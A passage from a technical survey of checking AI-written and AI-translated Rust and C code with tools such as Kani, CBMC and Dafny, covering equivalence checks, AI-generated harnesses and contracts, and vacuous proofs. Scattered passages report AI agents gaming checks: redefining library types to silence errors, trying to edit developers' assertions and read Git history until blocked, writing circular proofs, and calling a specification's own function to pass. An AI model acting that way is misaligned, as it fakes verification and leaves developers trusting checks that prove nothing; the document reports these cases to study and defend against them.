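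In a repair loop, each of these false alarms would have sent a correct translation back to the model, which would then have either wasted attempts or changed correct code to satisfy the harness. False alarms may also affect VERT's 2024 figures, since its loop counted any counterexample as a failed translation.

R2C2 found three real translation errors. In one, the C program stores a string's length in a 32-bit integer, so for a string of 2^32 + 3 characters it stores 3 and processes only three characters. The Rust version also stores 3, but then reads the whole string and panics when it runs past the end of a small array. A checker that unwinds loops 14 times can't process a string that long. The other two matter only when the computer runs out of memory. The C function then returns a null pointer, while the Rust function panics, which many programmers would accept.

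R2C2 also raises false alarms. Of its 26 counterexamples, 23 were wrong, mostly because it compares the compiled programs, and compilation can give a definite behaviour to C code whose behaviour is undefined. It failed on seven translations because they used features it doesn't support. A person also had to state which inputs each program accepts, such as only positive numbers. To stop the agents from making their own task easier, R2C2 lets them edit only their proof files and rejects any proof that adds an unproved assumption.

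Unbounded proofs take longer to produce. R2C2 needed an average of 23.3 minutes and $2.91 per translation, whereas VERT's testing and model checking stop after 120 seconds each. Kim and colleagues also tried R2C2 on a 312-line image-compression library. It validated the library's reading and writing functions, but the agent took 12.6 hours for one and 7 for the other.

They also ran a third tool, RustAssure (2025), which explores paths through both programs and compares their symbolic results. It validated 147 of the 519 translations, reported differences in 74 and gave no result for 298. Some projects run both programs on many generated inputs instead of attempting a proof. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*, a 2025 case study of a C-to-Rust translator, takes this approach and calls it weak equivalence checking.

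ESBMC, another bounded model checker, may eventually be used for this task. It began as a fork of CBMC, uses SMT solvers, and can now read the GOTO programs that Kani produces. The Rust Foundation's announcement *Expanding the Rust Formal Verification Ecosystem* says that the ESBMC team, with support from Amazon Web Services, is exploring ways to validate automated C-to-Rust translation, but it gives no results.

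### When the old program is wrong

A translation that matches the old program exactly copies its bugs. Katran, a program that Meta uses to distribute network traffic, has a line of C that should compare two values with `==` but assigns one to the other with `=`. A repair loop that required equal behaviour would push the model to reproduce the mistake.

Dasu, Santra and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Heimdall*, when they used AI to translate 115 eBPF programs from C to Rust. These are small programs that run inside the Linux kernel, for tasks such as filtering network traffic. Their tool, also called Heimdall, doesn't use Kani. It runs the compiled C and Rust programs symbolically and uses the Z3 solver to check whether their return values, stored data or output can differ.

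Heimdall proved 109 of the 115 translations equivalent to the originals. Three more passed in part, and the other three were too complex for the symbolic execution to finish. This is a much higher rate than VERT achieved for full verification, but the programs are unusually well suited to this kind of checking. Linux loads an eBPF program only if it can confirm that the program's execution is bounded, so a checker doesn't have to handle loops of unlimited length.

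When Z3 finds a difference, an AI model judges which program is at fault. If it picks the translation, the counterexample is sent back to guide a repair; otherwise Heimdall stops and reports a bug in the C program. Heimdall reported bugs in nine programs, and the developers have acknowledged and fixed eight of the bugs. Two of the nine exposed kernel memory addresses, which attackers can use to get round one of Linux's defences. In one of these two cases, a program that logs commands sent an 84-byte record without filling in all of it, so leftover kernel data was sent along with short commands. Rust's compiler rejects a record with missing fields.

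The proof of equivalence then has to leave out the executions that trigger the old bug, since the two programs should differ there. Heimdall also can't check whether a program does what its author intended. If the C code contains a mistake that breaks none of Heimdall's safety rules, and the Rust code repeats it, the two are equivalent and the translation passes.

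## Having an AI write the harnesses and specifications

Unlike a translated program, most code has no original to compare it against, so someone has to write a harness for it. They have to choose which functions to call and in what order, build symbolic inputs of the right types, and state the property to check. For a large component, they also have to set loop bounds and write stubs for the code outside the check.

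Writing harnesses and specifications by hand is slow. *AutoSOUP* (Amusuo, Le Lievre and colleagues, 2026) cites an Amazon Web Services report that suggests a rate of 1,500 lines of code per person-month. At that rate, one person would need about 55 years for the million lines that Claude's translation of Bun added in 11 days. Several recent tools hand parts of this work to an AI model, which draws on existing project material such as tests, assertions and documentation.

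### Turning tests into harnesses

A unit test is already part of a harness. It calls the functions in a sensible order, with inputs that the library accepts. Wang, Liu and Huang (2026), in *HarnessLLM*, use a language model to turn such tests into Kani harnesses. Their tool, also called HarnessLLM, first searches the MIR for functions that contain unsafe code or can panic, and then finds the tests that call them. One of their examples, shortened here, tests a function that writes a value as text:

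```rust
#[test]
fn encode_array() {
    let mut list = Value::new_array();
    list.push(Null).unwrap();
    assert_eq!(encode(list), "[null]");
}
```

If a test has several assertions, the model splits it into one function per assertion, each with only the statements that the assertion depends on. HarnessLLM runs these functions and drops any that make the same sequence of calls as another. The model then removes the assertion and turns the constants into parameters:

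```rust
fn scenario(v: Value) {
    let mut list = Value::new_array();
    list.push(v).unwrap();
    encode(list);
}
```

To check whether the model changed the code's behaviour, HarnessLLM runs the new function with the test's original constants and compares the calls it makes with those of the original.

The harness now needs a symbolic `Value`, a type that `kani::any()` doesn't support. HarnessLLM looks up the public functions that construct a `Value`, then the functions that construct their arguments, and so on until it reaches types that Kani can supply, such as integers. This gives a graph of which constructor depends on which. HarnessLLM converts the graph into step-by-step instructions, and the model follows them to write code like this:

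```rust
fn any_object() -> Object {          // an Object is one kind of Value
    let item: u32 = kani::any();
    let length: usize = kani::any();
    Object::new(item, length)        // a list of `length` copies of `item`
}
```

Building inputs with the library's own constructors helps avoid impossible values, such as the `Duration` with three billion nanoseconds that caused a false alarm earlier. But it can also leave out valid ones. This constructor repeats a single number, so the harness never tries a list with two different numbers.

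In the last step, Kani compiles the harness, and HarnessLLM sends any errors back to the model, for up to ten attempts. Models sometimes get rid of a compiler error by defining their own version of a type, so the harness no longer checks the real one. HarnessLLM therefore parses each attempt, and if the model has redefined a library type, it prompts the model to try again without the redefinition.

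Wang, Liu and Huang tested HarnessLLM with GPT-4.1 on nine Rust libraries with 494 tests. It extracted 294 scenarios and produced a harness that compiled for every one, taking an average of 145 seconds and costing $0.03 each. Autoharness, Kani's built-in generator, averaged 41% because it couldn't construct many of the libraries' own types. The paper reports an average extraction precision of 94.66% across the nine libraries, where precision is the share of scenarios that made the same calls as the original test. Adding up the libraries' counts gives 272 of 293, or 92.8%.

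### What the generated harnesses found

A harness that compiles may still time out or run into a feature Kani doesn't support. The paper doesn't report how many of the 294 harnesses passed, failed or gave no result when Kani ran them. It reports only that they exposed six bugs, all in pdf-rs, a library for reading PDF files. Five now have fixes.

One of the bugs is in a function that decodes UTF-16 text. It takes the bytes two at a time:

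```rust
data.chunks(2).map(|w| u16::from_be_bytes([w[0], w[1]]))
```

If the number of bytes is odd, the last chunk has only one byte and `w[1]` panics. Claude's translation of Bun had a similar fault. The existing test for this function used ten bytes, but the harness allowed any length from 0 to 9, so Kani also checked odd lengths.

Wang, Liu and Huang found this bug with a bound of 10 and unwinding assertions turned off. The panic is real, but a pass with those settings would not have been a proof.

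The harnesses can't find wrong results, because HarnessLLM removes every assertion about them. If `encode` returned an empty string for every list, the harness above would still pass. The model couldn't have kept the old assertion, since `"[null]"` is the right answer only for a list that contains one `Null`. Checking the result for every `Value` takes a more general property, such as that decoding the text returns the original value, and the test doesn't state one.

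### Choosing stubs and loop bounds

When a component is too large to check together with everything it calls, the harness needs stubs to replace some of the called functions. A stub that allows too few behaviors can hide a bug, as when a stub for a random number generator always returns 4. Allowing too many behaviors causes false alarms. In *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering*, Shanmuganathan, Richter and Wehrheim (2026) have an AI agent write the stubs and use CBMC to check them. The agent starts with a stub that can return anything. When CBMC reports a failure, the tool runs the real program on the same inputs. If the real program doesn't fail, the agent restricts the stub, and CBMC checks that the real function never breaks the new restriction.

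They demonstrate this on a small C function that should return a number from 0 to 10. It makes negative inputs positive and then cuts off anything beyond 10 in either direction. But a 16-bit number can't be larger than 32,767, so −32,768 has no positive counterpart. It stays negative, and the function returns −10. The agent needed four versions of the stub to isolate this bug:

| What the stub can return | CBMC's counterexample | Real program fails? |
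|---|---|---|
| Any 16-bit number | Input 0, result −67 | No |
| −10 to 10 | Input 0, result −4 | No |
| 0 to 10, or −10 | Input 0, result −10 | No |
| 0 to 10, or −10 if the input is −32,768 | Input −32,768, result −10 | Yes |

An agent that relied on the function's intended purpose might have written a stub that returns only values from 0 to 10. That stub would have hidden the bug, but CBMC would have rejected it because the real function can return −10.

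Shanmuganathan and colleagues then tried the agent, which ran on OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, on three known bugs in curl and libuv, two widely used C projects. The researchers told the agent which function to check, and it used the developers' existing assertions as the property, so it didn't have to invent a specification. Its harnesses exposed all three bugs, and running the real program prevented 11 false alarms. The harnesses were less useful for proving that the bugs were gone, since CBMC proved the corrected libuv function safe but reached no verdict on the two corrected curl functions.

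The agent also tried to change the developers' assertions and to look through earlier versions of the code. The team blocked both by making the source files read-only and cutting off access to the project's Git history.

AutoSOUP gives the model less freedom. An ordinary program directs the work and uses the model only for small pieces that the program can validate. It starts by checking a few functions, adds more while time and memory allow, and raises the bound only for loops that affect a memory-safety check. Amusuo and colleagues tested AutoSOUP on 177 components from four embedded operating systems. It produced valid harnesses and completed the checks for 93% of its targets, but exposed only two-thirds of the vulnerabilities in the evaluation, so a completed check with AI-chosen bounds and stubs can miss a real vulnerability.

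### Contracts from documentation

Unsafe Rust functions usually have conditions that callers must meet, which programmers are expected to document. *KaPilot* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to translate this documentation into Kani contracts. *KaPilot* and *HarnessLLM* share a first author, Minghua Wang.

In KaPilot, the model that writes the contract doesn't get the function's source code. KaPilot argues that a model given the code tends to describe what the code does, including its mistakes, and that the conditions for safe use often appear only in the documentation.

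In KaPilot, one agent turns the documentation into a list of single-condition requirements and cites the sentence each came from. Sometimes the agent has to follow a cross-reference, such as "the safety conditions of `offset_from` apply here too". A second agent writes the contract, and a third checks that the contract covers all the requirements and scores how well it matches them. Kani then checks the contract against the real function, and KaPilot sends any errors or counterexamples back for another attempt.

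After two contracts have passed, KaPilot tries to combine the less restrictive precondition with the more informative postcondition. The combined contract would cover more callers and guarantee more, but the function may not satisfy it, so Kani has to check it too.

One test case was `offset`, which moves a pointer by a given number of elements. Its documentation requires the old and new positions to lie in the same block of allocated memory. AutoSpec, an earlier tool adapted for Kani, works from the source code. It wrote three versions of the rule that the distance must not overflow but omitted the same-block rule, so Kani rejected the contract. KaPilot included both rules, and its contract passed.

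The main evaluation used 54 unsafe functions from the Rust standard library for which experts had already written contracts. Two of the researchers independently compared the generated contracts with the experts' versions:

| System | As good as the expert's, or better | Passed, but worse | Did not pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| KaPilot with Claude Sonnet 4 | 34 | 16 | 4 |
| KaPilot with GPT-5 | 31 | 17 | 6 |
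| KaPilot with DeepSeek-v3.2 | 28 | 15 | 11 |
| AutoSpec with GPT-5 | 17 | 23 | 14 |
| One prompt and up to ten rounds of Kani's errors, with GPT-5 | 8 | 20 | 26 |

The list of requirements mattered a great deal. When the team used a single prompt instead of the agent that checks and refines the list, only 6 of GPT-5's 54 contracts were as good as the experts'.

The contracts in the table's middle column are the worrying ones because Kani's output alone doesn't distinguish them from good ones. For `with_addr`, which returns a pointer with a new address, one generated postcondition requires only that the result isn't null. The expert's version also requires the result to have the requested address. Both pass, but a caller can't use the weaker one to prove that the pointer has the requested address.

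The team also tried 70 unsafe functions from popular Rust packages. With GPT-5, 50 of the contracts passed, but the team had no expert versions to compare them with. They suggest that shorter documentation may explain the lower pass rate. All three models date from 2025, so current ones would probably do better on both sets. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle, since GPT-5, the most expensive of the three, averaged $0.41 per function.

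Cook and colleagues ran a similar experiment, using a language model to turn the safety comments in the standard library into contracts. They call the approach preliminary and still require a person to review each contract before adding it. *ConVer* (2026) instead starts with one assertion about a whole program and has a model derive contracts for the individual functions that are just strong enough to prove it. ESBMC then checks the individual functions and the whole program, and the model revises the contracts until both checks pass.

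### Guessing loop invariants

KaPilot can write loop invariants too, but it rarely did. With GPT-5, it averaged 0.04 lines of them per standard library function. Kani could often unwind the loops instead, and the version of Kani that the team used accepted invariants only on `while` loops. (According to Delmas and colleagues, Kani now also handles `for` loops, by rewriting them.)

No algorithm can find an adequate invariant for every program, as *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) explains, but a checker can test a proposed one. This makes invariants well suited to guessing by a model, since a wrong guess wastes some time but can't produce a false proof.

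The time can add up, though. *A Contemporary Survey of Large Language Model Assisted Program Analysis* (2025) reports that models without examples often needed many attempts, each with another call to the verifier. It also describes a framework that uses bounded model checking to salvage parts of a wrong guess. Suppose a model proposes this for the earlier loop that counts `n` down to 1:

```
n >= 1  and  n < 100
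```

The loop can start from any number above zero, so a bounded check quickly finds a counterexample to `n < 100`. The framework discards that condition, keeps `n >= 1`, and combines the conditions it kept into a new candidate.

An early system of this kind, LEMUR, solved 107 of 133 problems in a benchmark for loop invariants, according to *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025). LEMUR used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the figure is weak evidence of what models can do now.

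### Hifitime: from no crashes to correct results

Delmas and colleagues' work on Hifitime is the most detailed account of AI-written contracts in a production Rust library. Hifitime is a high-precision date and time library that the Blue Ghost moon-landing mission used.

Hifitime stores a duration as a number of centuries plus a number of nanoseconds. The nanoseconds must total less than a century, except in the longest and shortest durations the type can hold. After each calculation, the function `normalize()` enforces this rule by carrying whole centuries over, much as 75 minutes becomes 1 hour and 15 minutes.

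The library's author began using Kani in 2022, with little experience of formal verification, and wrote 11 harnesses. The harnesses had no assertions about results and checked only for panics and similar failures, but they exposed eight categories of bug that the library's 78 tests had missed, including overflows in `normalize()`.

By 2024, the number of harnesses had grown to 168, some written by hand and some generated automatically. But 57 of 158 tool-generated harnesses hit the 60-second limit. Almost every operation calls `normalize()`, and Kani rechecked its loop inside every caller. Generating more harnesses would only have repeated the same slow check.

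Delmas and colleagues then used an AI coding assistant to add contracts. A researcher chose the functions, explained the subject matter and reviewed what the assistant proposed. The assistant wrote each contract into the source file, ran `cargo kani`, read the result and revised the contract if necessary. Kani's contracts are mostly ordinary Rust expressions, so the assistant didn't need a separate specification language.

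The first step was a postcondition for `normalize()` requiring the nanoseconds to be in range afterwards. Once Kani had verified it, harnesses for the callers could use this contract in place of the loop. In the end, 84 functions in the library of about 9,500 lines had postconditions and 41 had preconditions. All 153 harnesses passed, and each proved something about results as well as the absence of panics. A full run takes 42 minutes.

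Of the 153 harnesses, 12 were old ones that the team had converted and 141 were new. The paper describes the total as "up from 168", although 153 is lower, and doesn't explain what happened to the other 156 old harnesses. The new harnesses also check for panics, but it isn't clear whether they cover all the functions that the old ones did.

### The six new bugs

The new harnesses led to six bugs that nobody had known about:

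| Operation | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Converting a duration to nanoseconds | Subtracts where it should add | Wrong result |
| Multiplying a unit of time by the smallest 64-bit integer | The absolute value doesn't fit in the type | Panic |
| Multiplying a duration by a decimal number | An intermediate value becomes infinite | Breaks the loop invariant |
| Comparing two points in time | Equality ignores the sign, but ordering doesn't | Contradictory answers |
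| Comparing two durations | The same mismatch | Contradictory answers |
| Checking a date in the year 2,147,483,647 | The leap-year calculation overflows | Panic |

The wrong conversion affected durations below minus one century. A duration stored as −2 centuries and 5 nanoseconds is minus two centuries plus 5 nanoseconds, but the function subtracted the 5 nanoseconds. One of the new properties was that converting a duration to nanoseconds and back returns the original. Kani found a counterexample, and the fix changed one character.

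An existing test had asserted the wrong answer because its expected value came from the function's own output, so the team had to correct both the test and the code. The contract came instead from the documented meaning of the two fields. If the assistant had worked out the contract from the function's code, it might have copied the minus sign, and Kani would have accepted the mistake. KaPilot withholds the source to try to avoid this.

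The comparison faults arose because Hifitime treats a duration and its negative as equal, since they have the same length. That may be reasonable for durations, but the library applied the same rule to points in time, so one second before its reference date counted as equal to one second after it. Kani found this fault, and the team discovered the duration fault while tracing its cause.

Delmas and colleagues write that the original panic harnesses could not express any of these six properties. That is true of the wrong conversion and the comparisons, but two of the bugs are arithmetic overflows, which Kani checks for by default. A harness with no assertions would have caught them if it had called those functions with unrestricted inputs, so better coverage helped at least as much as contracts in finding these two.

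The infinite value turned up in the multiplication loop. Kani reported that the loop's invariant failed in the pass where the value overflowed, and the team added two guards to the code. With an invariant, Kani can check the loop on its own in 0.2 seconds. Checking the multiplication as part of the whole library takes up to 70 seconds with the invariant and is intractable without it.

### The three contracts that failed

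Delmas and colleagues argue that nobody has to trust the assistant's contracts, because Kani checks each one against the code. They support this with three contracts that failed at first:

| Problem | What Kani reported | The assistant's repair |
|---|---|---|
| A postcondition called the function it was describing, which doubled the formula | Timeout | Wrote the arithmetic out directly |
| A harness allowed every time scale, including one whose conversion uses a sine | Timeout | Allowed only International Atomic Time |
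| Kani's contract code doesn't work on a function that the compiler must be able to run at compile time | Compile error | Wrote a separate harness with assertions |

In each case, the assistant worked out the cause from Kani's output and fixed it in the same session. Because of the second fix, the proof no longer covers points in time on the other scales that Hifitime supports. A person who sees only the passing check could easily miss that restriction.

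None of the three contracts misdescribed the code. Two required too much computation to check, and one hit a Kani limitation. These cases show that an assistant can recover from a failed run, but they are weak evidence that contracts need no trust. Kani rejects a contract that the code violates, but it passes one that requires too little of the code, as happened for about three in ten of the functions in KaPilot's main evaluation. In Hifitime, the safeguard against such contracts was a researcher's review.

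## Checks that pass but prove too little

Kani passes any contract that the code meets, even one that a broken program would meet too. nwiizo (2026), in *テストが通ったコードは、どこまで正しいのか。Rustで考えるAI時代の形式検証*, a blog post on checking code in the age of AI, demonstrates this with a shop till. The till takes a price in yen and a discount in per cent, and an obvious property is that nobody pays more than the original price:

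```rust
#[kani::proof]
fn never_costs_more() {
    let price = kani::any::<u16>() as u32;
    let rate: u32 = kani::any();
    kani::assume(rate <= 100);
    assert!(total(price, rate) <= price);
}
```

A till that charges 0 yen for everything passes this check. So do tills that round differently. Ten per cent off 199 yen leaves 179.1 yen, and the shop has to charge a whole number. nwiizo compares two ways of getting one, roughly like this:

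```rust
fn total(price: u32, rate: u32) -> u32 {
    price * (100 - rate) / 100       // 179.1 becomes 179
}
fn alternative_total(price: u32, rate: u32) -> u32 {
    price - price * rate / 100       // 19.9 becomes 19, so 180
}
```

nwiizo's original test, that 25% off 1,000 yen is 750, can't tell them apart because that discount is exactly 250 yen. An ordinary test then ran both functions on all 6,619,136 combinations of a price up to 65,535 yen and a whole-number rate. They differ by one yen whenever the discount isn't a whole number of yen, which works out at about 94% of the combinations.

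Neither function is wrong until the shop chooses a rule. Suppose the rule is to round the amount to pay down. The amount on the receipt, y, is then at most the exact amount, and y + 1 is more than it. Multiplying everything by 100 avoids fractions:

```
100 × y  ≤  price × (100 − rate)  <  100 × (y + 1)
```

For the 199-yen item, 179 passes because 17,900 ≤ 17,910 < 18,000, and 180 and 0 both fail. Only one whole number satisfies the inequality for each price and rate, so asserting the inequality specifies the function completely.

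It still doesn't specify how the till should handle rounding and refunds. Two 105-yen items at 10% off cost 188 yen if the till rounds each item down, and 189 if it rounds the bill. If the shop rounds the bill but refunds 94 yen per item, a customer who returns both gets back 188 of the 189 yen. No check of `total` can establish which of these behaviors the shop wants.

### Assumptions that remove the hard cases

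A vacuous proof passes because its assumptions or its property leave nothing real to test. The extreme case is `kani::assume(false)`, which rules out every input, so the check passes whatever the code does. Delmas and colleagues therefore warn that assumptions need to be reviewed as carefully as the code.

Contradictory assumptions are usually less obvious than `false`. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a case from Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Researchers gave an AI tool a deliberately wrong step, that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The tool translated it into Lean with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false claim became provable. A Kani harness that declared `x` as a `u32` and assumed the same equation would have the same flaw.

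More often, an assumption leaves most inputs in but removes the ones that matter. A post by the Kani team, Kani (2023), checks a function that should return arrays with a special property: in every slice, the last number is at least the sum of the numbers before it. The harness picks an arbitrary slice:

```rust
let from: usize = kani::any();
let to: usize = kani::any();
kani::assume(from <= to && to < arr.len());
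let slice = &arr[from..to];       // stops just before `to`
```

Since `to` is always less than the length and each slice stops before `to`, no slice includes the last element. The array [5, 8, 20, 57, 70] passes, although 20 + 57 is more than 70.

A set of harnesses can also leave some inputs unchecked. nwiizo's till should accept rates up to 100 and reject anything higher. If one harness covers rates up to 100 and another covers rates from 102, each can check every rate in its range and still miss a till that accepts 101.

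Some restrictions are deliberate. Cook and colleagues note that harnesses may limit input size so that the unwinding assertions pass. The limit is visible in the harness but not in Kani's success message.

### Stubs and copied specifications

An ordinary stub can remove cases in the same way. Suppose the till looks up each item's discount in a database, and the harness replaces the lookup with a stub that returns any rate from 0 to 100. If the real lookup returns 255 for an item with no discount, `100 - rate` goes below zero and the till panics, but the check still passes. Delmas and colleagues use the term "conditional" for a proof that relies on an unchecked stub.

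A specification copied from the code can't disagree with it. If an AI model reads `alternative_total` and writes down what it does, the result is this:

```rust
assert!(y == price - price * rate / 100);
```

This check passes whether or not the shop wanted to round the discount. It is a strong specification in one sense, since it allows only one answer for each input.

*Agentic testing*, an experiment from September 2026, has several examples of AI agents checking code against itself. The agents, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote Rust implementations of the Zstd compression format under 30 sets of instructions, which included using Kani, Verus or another named tool. Agents told to use differential testing never wrote two full implementations to compare. Where a comparison might have caught a bug, they did the same thing twice and put the bug in both versions. One Verus proof assumed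 that three numbers were above 0 and no larger than a limit, then concluded the same thing.

Across formal tools, the agents mostly proved irrelevant properties. For example, they often got the order of a bitstream wrong, but their proofs were about simple arithmetic that wasn't a source of bugs. The agents had little guidance beyond the name of a tool, so the experiment shows what models do by default, not the best they can do.

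### Do AI-written specifications need to be trusted?

Delmas and colleagues had an AI assistant write contracts for Hifitime, and they conclude that "the specifications do not need to be trusted" because Kani verifies each one against the code. This is partly right, since Kani rejects a contract that the code breaks. If a contract passes but is weak, Kani can still safely use it to check the function's callers because, as with `gcd`, it may cause false alarms but can't make Kani miss a real failure.

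Kani can check that the code agrees with the contract, but not that the contract describes the program the user asked for. Suppose someone asks an AI model for a till that takes 10% off, and the model assumes that the till should round the discount. The model writes `alternative_total` and a contract with the same rule, Kani passes both, and a shop that uses the other rule overcharges by one yen on most sales. A contract from a separate source would have exposed the misunderstanding. In Hifitime, the contract that caught a wrong conversion was based on the documented meaning of the data, whereas an old test had copied the code's mistake.

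An AI assistant can make a failing contract pass by adding a precondition that excludes the failing inputs. Kani checks the precondition wherever a harness uses the contract in place of the function, but if no harness covers a caller, the precondition is an unchecked assumption.

Delmas and colleagues were more cautious in their method than in their claim. A researcher reviewed the assistant's contracts, and the paper lists wrong specifications among the threats to its validity. The claim is sound if it means that nobody has to trust the assistant about whether the code meets the contract, but it is not a reason to skip reading the contract.

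Tolmach and Klaus, of the verification company Runtime Verification, argue that specification is now the bottleneck. AI has made proofs much easier to produce, but someone still has to choose what to prove, at what level of detail and under which assumptions. "A valid proof of the wrong property is still the wrong result," they write. They were responding to an Anthropic engineer who had Claude formalise a codebase in Lean and got 16 proposed fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real, but say that such a run can't yet establish that the code is correct.

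They worry that when an AI rewrites a program in Lean or another modelling language, the proof is about the AI's version. In one benchmark they cite, AI-written formal models scored near 100% on syntax but about 46% on matching the real code. This worry applies only weakly to Kani, which translates the Rust program itself by fixed rules, so the gap arises mainly with stubs. Their other worry, that the specification may not express what the user wants, applies fully to Kani. They add that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement being proved instead of finding the bug. A company that sells expert verification has an interest in specifications being hard to get right, but independent measurements support the point.

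In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write Verus specifications for 581 programming-contest problems. They ran each specification as code on the contest's official tests and on "hacks", inputs that human competitors had devised to break wrong solutions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. The other leading models managed 51.1% to 57.8%, and sometimes failed on problems they could write correct code for. Some specifications left out conditions on the input, some accepted wrong answers and some rejected right ones. Newer models probably do better, but contest problems are also stated more precisely than most people would describe a till.

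### "Verified but Vacuous"

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) shows that a high pass rate can mean little. Claude Opus 4.7, the only model in the study, solved Python problems by writing programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and then translating them into Python. It made ten attempts at each of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a standard set of short coding tasks. Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs, or 99.1%.

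Of those 1,625 programs, 94.7% had no postcondition. Dafny had proved that they terminate and meet its other built-in requirements, but nothing about their answers. Another 3.4% had a postcondition that didn't refer to anything defined in a separate specification, and 1.9% had one that did. That last share was 2.7% on one harder set of Python problems and 2.3% on another.

The cause was probably the prompt, which the team had copied from an earlier study. Its example had no postcondition, and it listed expected outputs in statements that Dafny checks only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues blame the use of a single "verified" figure, which they split into three "surfaces" where verification can fail:

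| Surface | Question | Closest equivalent in Kani |
|---|---|---|
| A: acceptance | Does the verifier accept the proof? | The harness passes |
| B: binding | Does a postcondition refer to the separate specification? | The harness asserts something about the result |
| C: fidelity | Does the specification match what the user wanted? | None |

The test for surface B checks only for a name, so it rejects a good postcondition written out in full and accepts a named one that is always true. The 1.9% therefore doesn't measure the share of meaningful proofs. The programs weren't mostly wrong, since 92.6% of all attempts passed HumanEval's basic tests.

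The team also tested VCG, their own pipeline, on two sets of Rust problems. VCG writes and verifies Dafny code, translates it into Rust, and rejects any component whose postcondition doesn't refer to the specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one set, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed on the other. Specifications that didn't match the problems are a likely cause, but errors in the translation or the tests could explain some failures. Of the 1,316 verified programs that passed the tests on the second set, only 535 also passed a stricter evaluation, which checks whether the precondition fits the problem and the postcondition rejects wrong answers.

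These percentages don't carry over to Kani, which the study didn't test. They depend on one model, one prompt and Dafny's rules about what to prove. Also, a Kani harness with no assertions still proves something useful because of Kani's built-in checks. But the distinction between the surfaces does apply to Kani. The harnesses that Wang and colleagues generated from unit tests contain no assertions about results, so all of them would fail the Kani equivalent of surface B. Even a 99% pass rate for such harnesses wouldn't show whether the code gives right answers.

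Vempaty and colleagues have a stake in the subject, because Emergence AI advertises its checks against vacuous proofs in *VCG*, its announcement of the pipeline. However, the figures they report for VCG's own failures are not flattering.

### Reachability checks

Kani's main tool for detecting overly restrictive assumptions is `kani::cover!`. A cover check succeeds if at least one execution satisfies its condition, unlike an assertion, which fails if any execution violates it. According to Kani's design document *Cover statement*, the aim is to confirm that assumptions haven't ruled out a case the user cares about.

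In the slice example, the Kani team asked whether the slice could ever be the whole array:

```rust
kani::cover!(slice.len() == arr.len());
```

Kani reported that this was impossible, which revealed the mistake. The team then changed the slice to include the element at `to`, but another cover check showed that this made an empty slice impossible. Restoring the original slice and assuming `to <= arr.len()` satisfied both checks. The faulty array then failed verification, as it should have from the start.

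Someone has to think of each case to cover. If the team had written a cover check only for empty slices, the first version would have looked fine. A single execution is also enough to satisfy a cover check, so the check can't show that the harness includes every input of that kind. Contradictory assumptions are easier to notice because Kani marks the assertions after them as unreachable, but the harness still passes.

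Dafny does some of this automatically. Its *Proof dependencies* (2023) describes an option that warns when a proof succeeds without using the statement it was supposed to prove, which indicates contradictory assumptions. Tomb and Joshi use the same idea in *Static coverage in deductive software verification* to find code that could change in any way without making the proof fail.

### Planting bugs

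A cover check can't detect a weak property, because a `total` that always returns 0 still handles every price and rate. Planting that bug on purpose tests the property itself. If the harness still passes, the property is too weak. The rounding inequality rejects both this change and `alternative_total`.

Tools can generate such changes automatically. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes a method that makes up to five faulty versions of a correct program by changing operators, such as + to −, and uses a language model to create subtler faults if those aren't enough. The faulty versions help find inputs for which a specification accepts incorrect output.

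Altered code can pass even when the specification isn't weak, because some changes, such as multiplying two numbers in the opposite order, have no effect. A failure can be ambiguous too, because many verifiers reject a program whenever they can't complete the proof. *DafnyCert* (2026) therefore adds a separate way to certify that a specification is weak. Kani's counterexamples make a failure clearer, but a timeout on the altered code doesn't show whether the specification is weak.

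Planting bugs also can't show that the specification and the code are based on the same misunderstanding. The assertion copied from `alternative_total` would catch every planted bug that changes the price, but the shop would still be using the wrong rounding rule.

### Independent specifications

One way to catch a shared misunderstanding is to have separate agents write the specification and the code from the same description. Maji (2026) tried this with clinical trial entry criteria, such as age limits, in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*. One model wrote a Dafny specification, and another wrote code to satisfy it.

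When both models received the same list of facts already extracted from the text, Dafny accepted the code at the first attempt in 50 of 52 cases, and the specifications caught every planted bug. But the shared list gave the models no chance to interpret the text differently. Maji then had each model read the text for itself. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, the code met the specification in 54 of 91 cases (59.3%). With a newer pair, GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.4-mini, the rate was only 34.4%.

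Some of this disagreement came from the instructions, which had one model read the text literally and the other infer what the doctors meant. The low figures are still useful because each mismatch points to a passage that someone should clarify. A match is weaker evidence because two models can misread a sentence in the same way. Models can also cheat. In one case, the code passed by calling the specification's own function, so Maji had to check for that separately.

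### Reading only the specification

A reviewer can also read the specification instead of the code and use Kani to check that the code meets it. For the till, this means reading one inequality, and for a long function with a short contract it could save a lot of work. The reviewer also has to read the assumptions, stubs and bounds, since any of them can narrow the proof.

Experts also write faulty specifications. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports that the formal specification for Cryspen's Rust implementation of ML-KEM, an encryption standard, had differed from the official standard since its first version in August 2024. A senior Cryspen researcher had written it, and the project had told its proof tool to accept the relevant part without a proof, so the tool didn't catch the mismatch. This is a critic's account in a public dispute with Cryspen. Using an AI reviewer instead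 of an expert is cheap but unreliable. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, an AI judge missed 26% of the faulty specifications that the tests caught.

Concrete examples make a specification easier to judge. Microsoft Research's *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (2026) proposes writing a small test and proving that it always succeeds, as a way to judge whether the specification is precise enough. In Kani, a verified contract can stand in for the till:

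```rust
#[kani::proof]
#[kani::stub_verified(total)]
fn receipt_for_199_yen() {
    assert!(total(199, 10) == 179);
}
```

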